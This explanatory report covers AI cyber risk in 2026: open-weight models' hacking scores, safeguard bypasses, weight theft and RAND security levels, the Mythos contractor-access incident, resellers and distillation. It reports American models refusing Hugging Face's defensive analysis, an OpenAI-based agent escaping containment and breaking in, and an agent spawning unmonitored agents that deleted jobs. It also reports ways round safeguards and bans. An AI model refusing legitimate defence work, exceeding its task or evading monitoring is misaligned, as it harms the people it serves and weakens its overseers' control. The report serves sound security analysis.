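The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights in late July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had done that before, and the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

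Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 on none. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. (The testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have been less helpful to an attacker.)

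The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of the model, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise describes progress short of the frontier. Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model had solved until early 2026. The model found no confirmed new flaws in the real software used in the firm's hardest test.

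Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, weeks later, on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and published them on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In its own description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had grown "faster than we expected". By the company's figures, it was slightly better than leading closed models at finding flaws but still behind them at exploiting what it found.

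The delay didn't produce strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so it has an interest in this result. But Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

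### From a closed model to a free one

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability at the start of April. With a gap of 4 to 7 months, anyone could download an equally capable model between the start of August and the start of November. With the gap of 6 to 10 months that AISI had found for most of 2025, that date would have fallen between October and the following February. The shorter gap leaves defenders two or three months less to prepare.

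Events in 2026 came close to this example. In April, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded in two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Fasano and colleagues regard it as the development they had feared in April. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

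Other testers give different estimates of GLM-5.3's ability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part, put it about four months behind the leading American systems, which would make it level with the models of late April. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimates a gap of 6 to 7 months, which would make it level with models from January or February, before the jump. GLM-5.3 succeeded in three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in nine of ten on a somewhat different set. Someone worried about criminals finding flaws faster should probably assume that the abilities of April's leading models were freely available by the end of August. There is less reason to assume this about the ability to carry out long attacks alone.

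The next gap could be quite different, because past gaps show no steady trend. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in general ability between several prominent open-weight models and closed models on the day each open-weight model was released. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and, in 2026, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. These figures count from the day the matching closed model went on sale, and its developer may have had that ability in private for some time before then.

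Closed models can jump ahead, as they did in April, and AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match that jump. Open models can jump too, because further training can make a public model more capable than it was at release. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training. According to the company's figures in KIberblick, this training raised the score on the test of browser exploits from 24.4 to 54.4 in about two months.

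Developers' decisions also affect the gap. According to @IT, RedMonk finds that the time between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights has generally grown, and that the reasons for the delay have shifted from safety reviews to business. Meta, which did more than any other American company to popularise open weights, has kept its recent Muse Spark model closed. If the leading Chinese companies did the same, the gap could widen sharply even if their technical ability stayed the same.

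### Attempts to make publication safer

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company retrained the larger model to be as capable as it could make it at hazardous biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. Compared with other open models, it was at most slightly better at biology and not much better at hacking. OpenAI took these results as support for publishing the weights.

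The method is better than testing only the safety-trained version of a model, because an attacker would not use that version. But it measures only the worst that one team could do with the techniques available at the time. The gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 gives some idea of how much a later team might improve the same base model, although few attackers have Z.ai's resources.

Other researchers have tried to make safety training harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined this and a similar defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat both. A defender has to anticipate every kind of retraining before release,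 because an attacker can then take years to find one that works.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start may be more effective. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models contained little knowledge of the subject but otherwise performed as well as unfiltered ones. They withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had. But the models could still use the missing information when the researchers included it in the request. An attacker could therefore get around much of the protection by supplying the right documents or connecting the model to a search engine. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger one may be better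 at inferring what its developers left out.

Moonshot has since tried filtering on a leading model. It removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November, because it did not want an open release to push the limits of hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. The reduction was modest, probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens is easier to separate from a model's other knowledge, so filtering may work better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks.

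### The case for openness

Hospitals, banks and ministries can run an open model without sending confidential data to an outside company. Nobody can withdraw the model or suddenly change its behaviour, which matters to anyone building a system that has to last for years. Some safety research also requires the weights, because a paid service gives researchers little ability to examine or alter what happens inside a model. AISI, which warns about the irreversible risk, uses open models for some of this work.

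Supporters of openness gained a practical example in July 2026, when an agent built on OpenAI's technology escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts published models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the data from the attack, leading American models refused the task because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Soni and Singh's Reuters report, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Its co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions.

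The case shows that strict safeguards can fail the people they are meant to protect, but it gives less support to Delangue's remedy. OpenAI soon admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access. If Hugging Face had had that access beforehand, it might not have needed an open model. However, vetting favours large and well-known organisations, and a small water company with an intruder in its network can download an open model sooner than it can fill in an application.

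Publishing weights also affects the risk that a faction might seize power with a model nobody else has. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties can use a published model, and the government cannot switch it off. These groups would still be at a disadvantage, because the plotters would have the newest closed model and everyone else would have one some months older.

Many supporters of open release argue that decisions should consider only a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that already posed by search engines, existing software and other models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to name a specific threat, establish how serious it already was and how well existing defences worked, and only then estimate what an open model would add. Most of the studies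 they reviewed had skipped some of these steps, so they concluded that there was too little evidence to show how much risk open models added.

This test is sound for a single release, and OpenAI applied it when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. It works less well for a long series of releases. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. The comparison can also change after publication. When closed developers strengthen their safeguards, an old open model that once added no risk becomes the easiest way to get help that other services have stopped giving.

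Most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. Supporters of openness can fairly cite this, but the true proportion is unknown. Developers of closed models can monitor their users and report what they find, while criminals who run an open model on private machines leave no such record.

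Critics have long accused closed developers of warning about open models because restrictions would protect their business. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. The dispute returned in July 2026, when the White House suggested it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. More than 70 companies signed a letter against prohibiting open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and @IT reports that the number reached 235 by the end of the week. Anthropic did not sign. Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI income from closed models, signed a day late, which suggests that not all closed developers want a ban.

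Businesses on the other side also have a financial interest. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and Hugging Face's business depends on hosting them. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to look for independent tests, and those of GLM-5.3 support Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking ability and weak safeguards. The tests do not settle whether governments should restrict such models, since a restriction in one country would not affect copies already downloaded elsewhere.

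## Theft, leaks and weak suppliers

A developer that keeps its model closed must still copy the weights to many machines, some of which belong to other companies. It must also let people use the model, including contractors it has never met. A hostile actor that cannot buy or download the weights can therefore look for the least protected machine, employee or supplier. In April 2026 a few members of a private online forum found such a weakness and gained access to one of Anthropic's most restricted models, though not to its weights.

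### Where the weights and keys are

During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, and the developer regularly saves copies so that a breakdown doesn't waste weeks of work. Once the model is ready, researchers experiment on it, other staff use it in their daily work, and the developer runs many copies at once to serve the public. RAND treats these four as separate settings to protect, along with a fifth in which an outside organisation runs the model on its own premises. Developers also rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, whose engineers maintain the machines that hold the weights.

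Access keys are far smaller than weights and more widely shared. A key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it may use the model. Customers build keys into their software, and developers also give them to outside testers, partners who try a model before release, and contractors who rate its answers. A stolen key works only until the developer cancels it, but testers and contractors sometimes have keys to models that the public can't use, or to versions with fewer safeguards.

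RAND interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, nearly all of which attackers had already used against other targets. Some exploit outdated software or misconfigured storage. Others involve deceiving, bribing or threatening an employee, tampering with a supplier's product, or walking into a building. Strong protection against one of these does little against the rest. A company with a heavily guarded main data centre can still lose the weights if a researcher leaves a copy on a poorly protected server. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

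The specialists also estimated attackers' chances of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model. RAND puts them at less than 20% for an amateur and more than 80% for the most capable state. These estimates assume a victim with only the basic defences of an average technology firm, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. They are therefore not the odds of stealing a model from a leading company.

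### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five levels of security, one for each class of attacker on its scale. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Strong passwords with a second check, regular software updates, access limited to what each job needs |
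| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Encrypted weights that stay on servers, guarded data centres, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person, constant monitoring |
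| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking services | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, encryption of weights even during use, vetting of investors |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, equipment made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |

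Levels 4 and 5 differ in how much a state wants the weights. Level 4 should stop the kind of operation that leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year, while level 5 covers the handful of operations that matter most to them. These states may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so RAND assumes they can break through any single defence. It asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

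Because model weights are such large files, defenders can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves a data centre, which wouldn't work for know-how. At ten gigabits per second, copying out a file the size of Kimi K3's weights, 1.56 terabytes, would take about 20 minutes. A limit of one megabyte per second would stretch that to 18 days and give staff more time to notice. But a popular service also has to send answers to its customers, so the limit can't be very low. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and almost free, while others expected it to obstruct customers more than thieves.

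The specialists also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought restricting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. Opinions differed most about the top two levels, ranging from the view that level 3 would be enough against anyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a top state. RAND considered level 5 unattainable in 2024. It offered the levels as a guide for security teams rather than a standard for certifying companies, so placing a company at a particular level requires a good deal of judgement.

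### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' security, as saying that neither was "even fully at" level 3. If she is right, the companies could probably keep out most criminals but not a determined Chinese intelligence service.

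Anthropic had already said much the same about itself. It introduced its present standard for protecting weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). "Level 3" refers to Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. According to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the standard covers attacks by criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not by sophisticated insiders or states that use new combinations of unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer could stop those attackers. It lists ten controls, including approval by two people for access to weights, limits on outgoing data and physical security keys. The public version of its report omits caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six.

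Cloud companies make the standard harder to assess. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy that promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The post disputes whether Anthropic could keep that promise while other large companies ran the machines holding its weights. A cloud company caught stealing from customers would risk its whole business, so theft ordered by its management seems unlikely. A spy among its employees is a more plausible danger, and Anthropic has less control over how another company vets its employees than over how it vets its own.

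Anthropic responded to the newspaper's report by saying that defending against advanced state hackers would take more investment. It also said that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security and required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported by Protothema, a Greek news site.

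Two days before the report, the US National Security Agency had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A spy might be able to steal such a discovery without stealing any weights, because a researcher's notes on a new way to break a code could fit in an email. RAND's levels concern the protection of weights, so even a company at level 5 might have to do more to protect those notes.

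### The Mythos Preview incident

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited the model to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how the group gained access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also knew something of how Anthropic had set up earlier models, because hackers had taken that information from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. They used the contractor's access and this knowledge to guess where the new model was. Neither the contractor nor Mercor held the weights, but weaknesses at both helped outsiders reach the model.

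The group used Mythos regularly for about two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person who feared reprisals, so outsiders can't be sure what the group did. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

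In August Anthropic published more about what was probably the same incident, although it didn't mention the forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a platform for collecting training data and obtained an access key. They worked for data-labelling companies, which pay people to rate and correct a model's answers. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or broken into its core network.

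Cancelling the key was enough because the contractors had not copied the weights. Anthropic acted quickly, but only after someone told it about the problem. A more discreet group might have kept access longer, and two weeks with a strong hacking model could be enough to find flaws that remain useful after access ends.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online group could get access, China already had it, but he offered no evidence. He argued more convincingly that each new participant increased the chance of a leak, and that thousands of people probably had access at the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had admitted.

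The same report described a larger failure involving Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological-weapons filters for roughly 50,000 people, along with the system that would have recorded suspicious requests. The suppliers, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic concluded that a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of the suppliers before April 2026.

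When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model search the 133 million exchanges. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about the eleven months in question, though only if the model flagged the right conversations. Anthropic thought the discovery made it more likely that other such gaps existed.

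### Leaks and thefts of weights

The best-known leak of weights came after Meta began offering its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them in February 2023. About a week later someone posted the files on a public forum, and they spread too widely for Meta to recover. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of a leading model.

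In each leak, the developer had already sent the weights to outsiders, one of whom appears to have passed them on. Neither required a break-in at the developer, so the leaks are better evidence about the danger of sharing weights with partners than about hackers' ability to steal them from a data centre. Leading closed developers now send their best weights to far fewer outsiders.

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have been publicly confirmed since. The assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic concerned how well the companies could resist theft. According to *חשש בארה"ב*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, the Financial Times gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

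States have the means to try to steal AI models. The security firm CrowdStrike saw activity linked to China rise by 150% in 2024, and Chinese operations have breached Microsoft and the US State Department, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*. There may not yet have been a state theft of a frontier model, perhaps because copying a model's answers or downloading an open model was easier, or a theft may have gone undetected. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by such attackers go undiscovered for years.

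Copying also does no damage that would alert the owner. In an incident Anthropic disclosed in August, an employee gave an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other, unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record of the agent's actions to confirm this. If that agent had copied files instead, the company might never have known. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of its sensitive computers.

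A company that discovers an intrusion may not disclose it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI told its staff, but the public learned of the breach from a newspaper more than a year later. A state that had stolen a model would have even less reason to disclose the theft. If the stolen model helped one of its laboratories improve suddenly, the laboratory could credit its own researchers, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove because open models are improving so quickly.

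### What stronger security costs and who should pay

Moving beyond level 3 would change how a developer works. The changes Rosen lists are isolation from outside networks, stricter control of suppliers and tighter limits on employees' access. Researchers make progress by running many small experiments on a model, and each of these measures slows those experiments or reduces the number of people who can run them.

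Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of the resources required, describing a company-wide push that began in April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most work on new features. It cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. According to ynet, a spokesperson said the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The December rating still put Anthropic no higher than level 3.

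In 2024 RAND named several security measures for AI developers to adopt first, such as keeping all copies of a model's weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. None was in wide use at the time, although RAND thought developers could introduce them all within a year. Anthropic has since adopted several of them in some form, which is evidence against the claim that companies won't pay for security unless they are forced to. Such measures protect the company's own business as well as the public, so it has good commercial reasons to pay for them.

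The claim is more convincing for levels 4 and 5. If a foreign state steals a developer's weights, the developer loses part of its lead, but the stolen model will be outdated within a year or so. If the state uses the model to sabotage another country's power grid, that country bears most of the damage. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the public would want. Competition widens this gap, because six weeks is a large part of a developer's lead when open models are only 4 to 7 months behind and closed rivals may be closer.

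Anthropic's own policy reflects this problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the revised policy separates what the company will do alone from what it would like all developers to be required to do. Its recommendations for the whole industry include RAND's level 4 and protection against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also says the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to." A common rule would keep a careful developer from falling behind its domestic rivals, but the developer could still fall behind foreign ones.

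Developers would need help from governments as well as money. Rosen wants the companies to have access to specialised expertise and classified threat assessments, and RAND thinks that reaching level 5 would probably require help from the national security services. But security clearances could exclude many foreign-born researchers, and customers abroad might distrust a model that American intelligence agencies helped to guard. Restricting access to a few dozen people would also leave fewer staff able to notice if the company's leaders were secretly training a model to be loyal to them.

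Heavy spending on protecting a model is easier to justify when the model is unreleased and ahead of anything on the market, particularly if defenders need a few extra months to repair their systems. It is harder to justify for an old model, since an open model may soon offer similar abilities to everyone. The gap between closed and open models could also widen, in which case protection would delay hostile groups for longer. Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as developers block the easier ways of obtaining a model's abilities. It also expects its defences to become harder to maintain as it puts computing power in more places, with suppliers whose security varies.

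Developers may have to decide before anyone can settle these questions, because some protections have to be built into the data centres. According to a study described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, even the most advanced data centres under construction are probably vulnerable to model theft. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the study, warns that dozens of sites could be impossible to refit to the necessary standard. RAND also thought that reaching the highest security level would mean rethinking how companies build data centres, and that some of the work could take years.

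## Disguised customers, resellers and copying by distillation

Guarding a data centre does not stop a hostile actor from signing up as a customer under a false name. A developer with millions of users knows most of them only by an email address, a payment card and the internet address they connect from, and a hostile actor can forge, steal or borrow all three. Once it has an account, it can use the model like any other customer, and it can save the model's answers and train its own model on them.

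### How a reseller hides its customers

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but middlemen sell access to people in barred countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes these services, known as transfer stations. A station opens thousands of accounts under false identities and pays with fake or stolen cards, or uses access keys stolen from real companies. When a customer sends a request, the station forwards it to Claude from one of its accounts and passes back the answer. Anthropic sees only an account that appears to belong to someone in Singapore or Japan.

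One account that Anthropic investigated looked like a single user but was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had Claude draft a grant application for research on poxviruses at a state-associated laboratory. When customers share an account, it is hard for a developer to work out what any of them wants. Banning the account cuts them all off but doesn't reveal who they are, and they can return through another one. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once, and resellers that replaced banned accounts within hours.

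A stolen access key hides an attacker better than a fake customer account does, because it belongs to a real business that has already passed the developer's checks. The only sign the developer can see is unusual activity on the account. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Sometimes the developer doesn't see the requests. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services, and Amazon promises customers that it won't share their requests or the answers with the model's developer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, points out that someone who spreads requests over several such services shows each of them only a fragment. Privacy is a large part of what honest customers pay for,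 so cloud companies have reason to keep that promise.

### The underground market in access

In 2026, Google's threat researchers saw a sharp rise in what they call LLM-jacking, which covers both the sale of stolen log-ins for AI services and the theft of computing power to run models. They found sellers on underground markets offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Financial Times report. A 97% discount would cut the price of the most expensive individual subscriptions from about $200 a month to about $6. Some sellers guarantee access and supply a free replacement if the developer bans the first account, so a ban does little more than briefly interrupt the buyer's access.

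These figures count advertised offers and don't show how many were genuine or who bought them, but they suggest that price is no longer much of an obstacle for a gang or a lone individual. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat researchers, says companies are only beginning to learn how much AI they will use, so they may not notice when a thief uses their account.

Other criminals and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there, much as earlier hackers used strangers' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Google linked one such case to a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. A group that has downloaded an open-weight model but owns no chips can therefore run it without answering a cloud company's questions.

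Some resellers also make money by saving their customers' conversations with American models, often without the customers' knowledge, and selling them to AI companies that want training material. This may help explain how they can charge so little.

### How distillation works

To copy a stronger model's abilities, a company sends that model, called the teacher, a list of questions chosen to cover the skills it wants. It saves the answers, discards the poor ones and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report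 based on more than 300 Chinese documents.

During training, the student receives a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program calculates a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher produced. If p was 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, and if it was 0.9, about 0.1. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty across all answers, so the student becomes more likely to produce what the teacher would produce.

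Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who named distillation in 2015, trained the student model to match the teacher model's probabilities for all the possible answers. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text, not these probabilities. Many American developers also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, because it teaches a student far more than a bare answer does, but copiers have repeatedly found ways around this.

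A teacher model can help train a student model even when the student doesn't imitate its text. CNAS lists two such uses: cleaning errors out of training data and grading the student's attempts at difficult problems. Grading matters most in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries many approaches and the training software rewards those that work. Checking a sum is easy, but judging whether a student has correctly rewritten a large program takes a very capable model.

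Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation from a frontier model can help a student model develop dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, because the teacher's filters and monitoring stay with its developer and a copier has no reason to include refusals in the training examples. A company that wants a safe student has to add safeguards itself.

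Safeguards can still hinder copying. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. If a developer protects only its newest model, or is the only developer to protect its models, copiers may just switch to less protected ones.

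### Permitted and covert distillation

Distillation works the same way whether or not the owner of the original model has agreed to it. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and that Google Cloud and OpenAI offer customers official ways to do so. Reuters describes the practice as legal and common in many countries. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

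Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean covert, industrial-scale copying without permission, typically through fake accounts and stolen cards or keys. CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" only for unauthorised copying for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. If a French company used fake accounts in the same way, its copying would meet Anthropic's definition but not CNAS's.

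The law is clearer about how people get access to a model than about whether they may copy it. Paying for access with a stolen card is a crime, whether or not the copying is. According to Just Security, it is a new question for the courts whether a large collection of a model's answers can count as a stolen trade secret. In any case, American prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China.

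### Anthropic's seven cases

In its report of 10 September 2026, Anthropic attributed recent campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Trained several versions of Qwen on Claude's reasoning, and used Claude in its own AI research |
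| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answered some of its customers with Claude and saved part of the results for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected users of programming tools |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude mostly to clean reasoning it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Ran its customers' saved sessions through Claude to make training data |

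The totals cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's exchanges come to about 860,000 a day, a little over half of Alibaba's average across three months. Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. After Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so rival companies apparently use the same resellers.

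The other two companies obtained other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime bought them from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, which offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the reseller to collect training data.

In February Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. In a June letter to two senators, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba alone, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). The higher count could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

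Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in February amounted to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were of similar length, they would amount to between 1.4 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. Volume is a poor measure of the ability gained, though, because some requests only cleaned or graded data, and because a few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a model a lot.

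Anthropic is confident about who was behind these campaigns, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its records. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026).

### Customers who did not know they were using Claude

Anthropic found that Moonshot sometimes secretly forwarded requests from customers of its Kimi models to Claude, through a network of 5,380 false accounts, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This gave it better answers for its customers and examples for training its own models.

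In these cases, the developer and the user did not know about each other. Anthropic believes that one user was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. This user loaded surveillance footage of one person, from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked what they thought was Kimi whether that person was behaving abnormally. The traffic DeepSeek relayed included requests from an IT operator working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry. An American company was therefore probably providing AI to people working for two rival militaries, although neither user had disguised themselves to get it.

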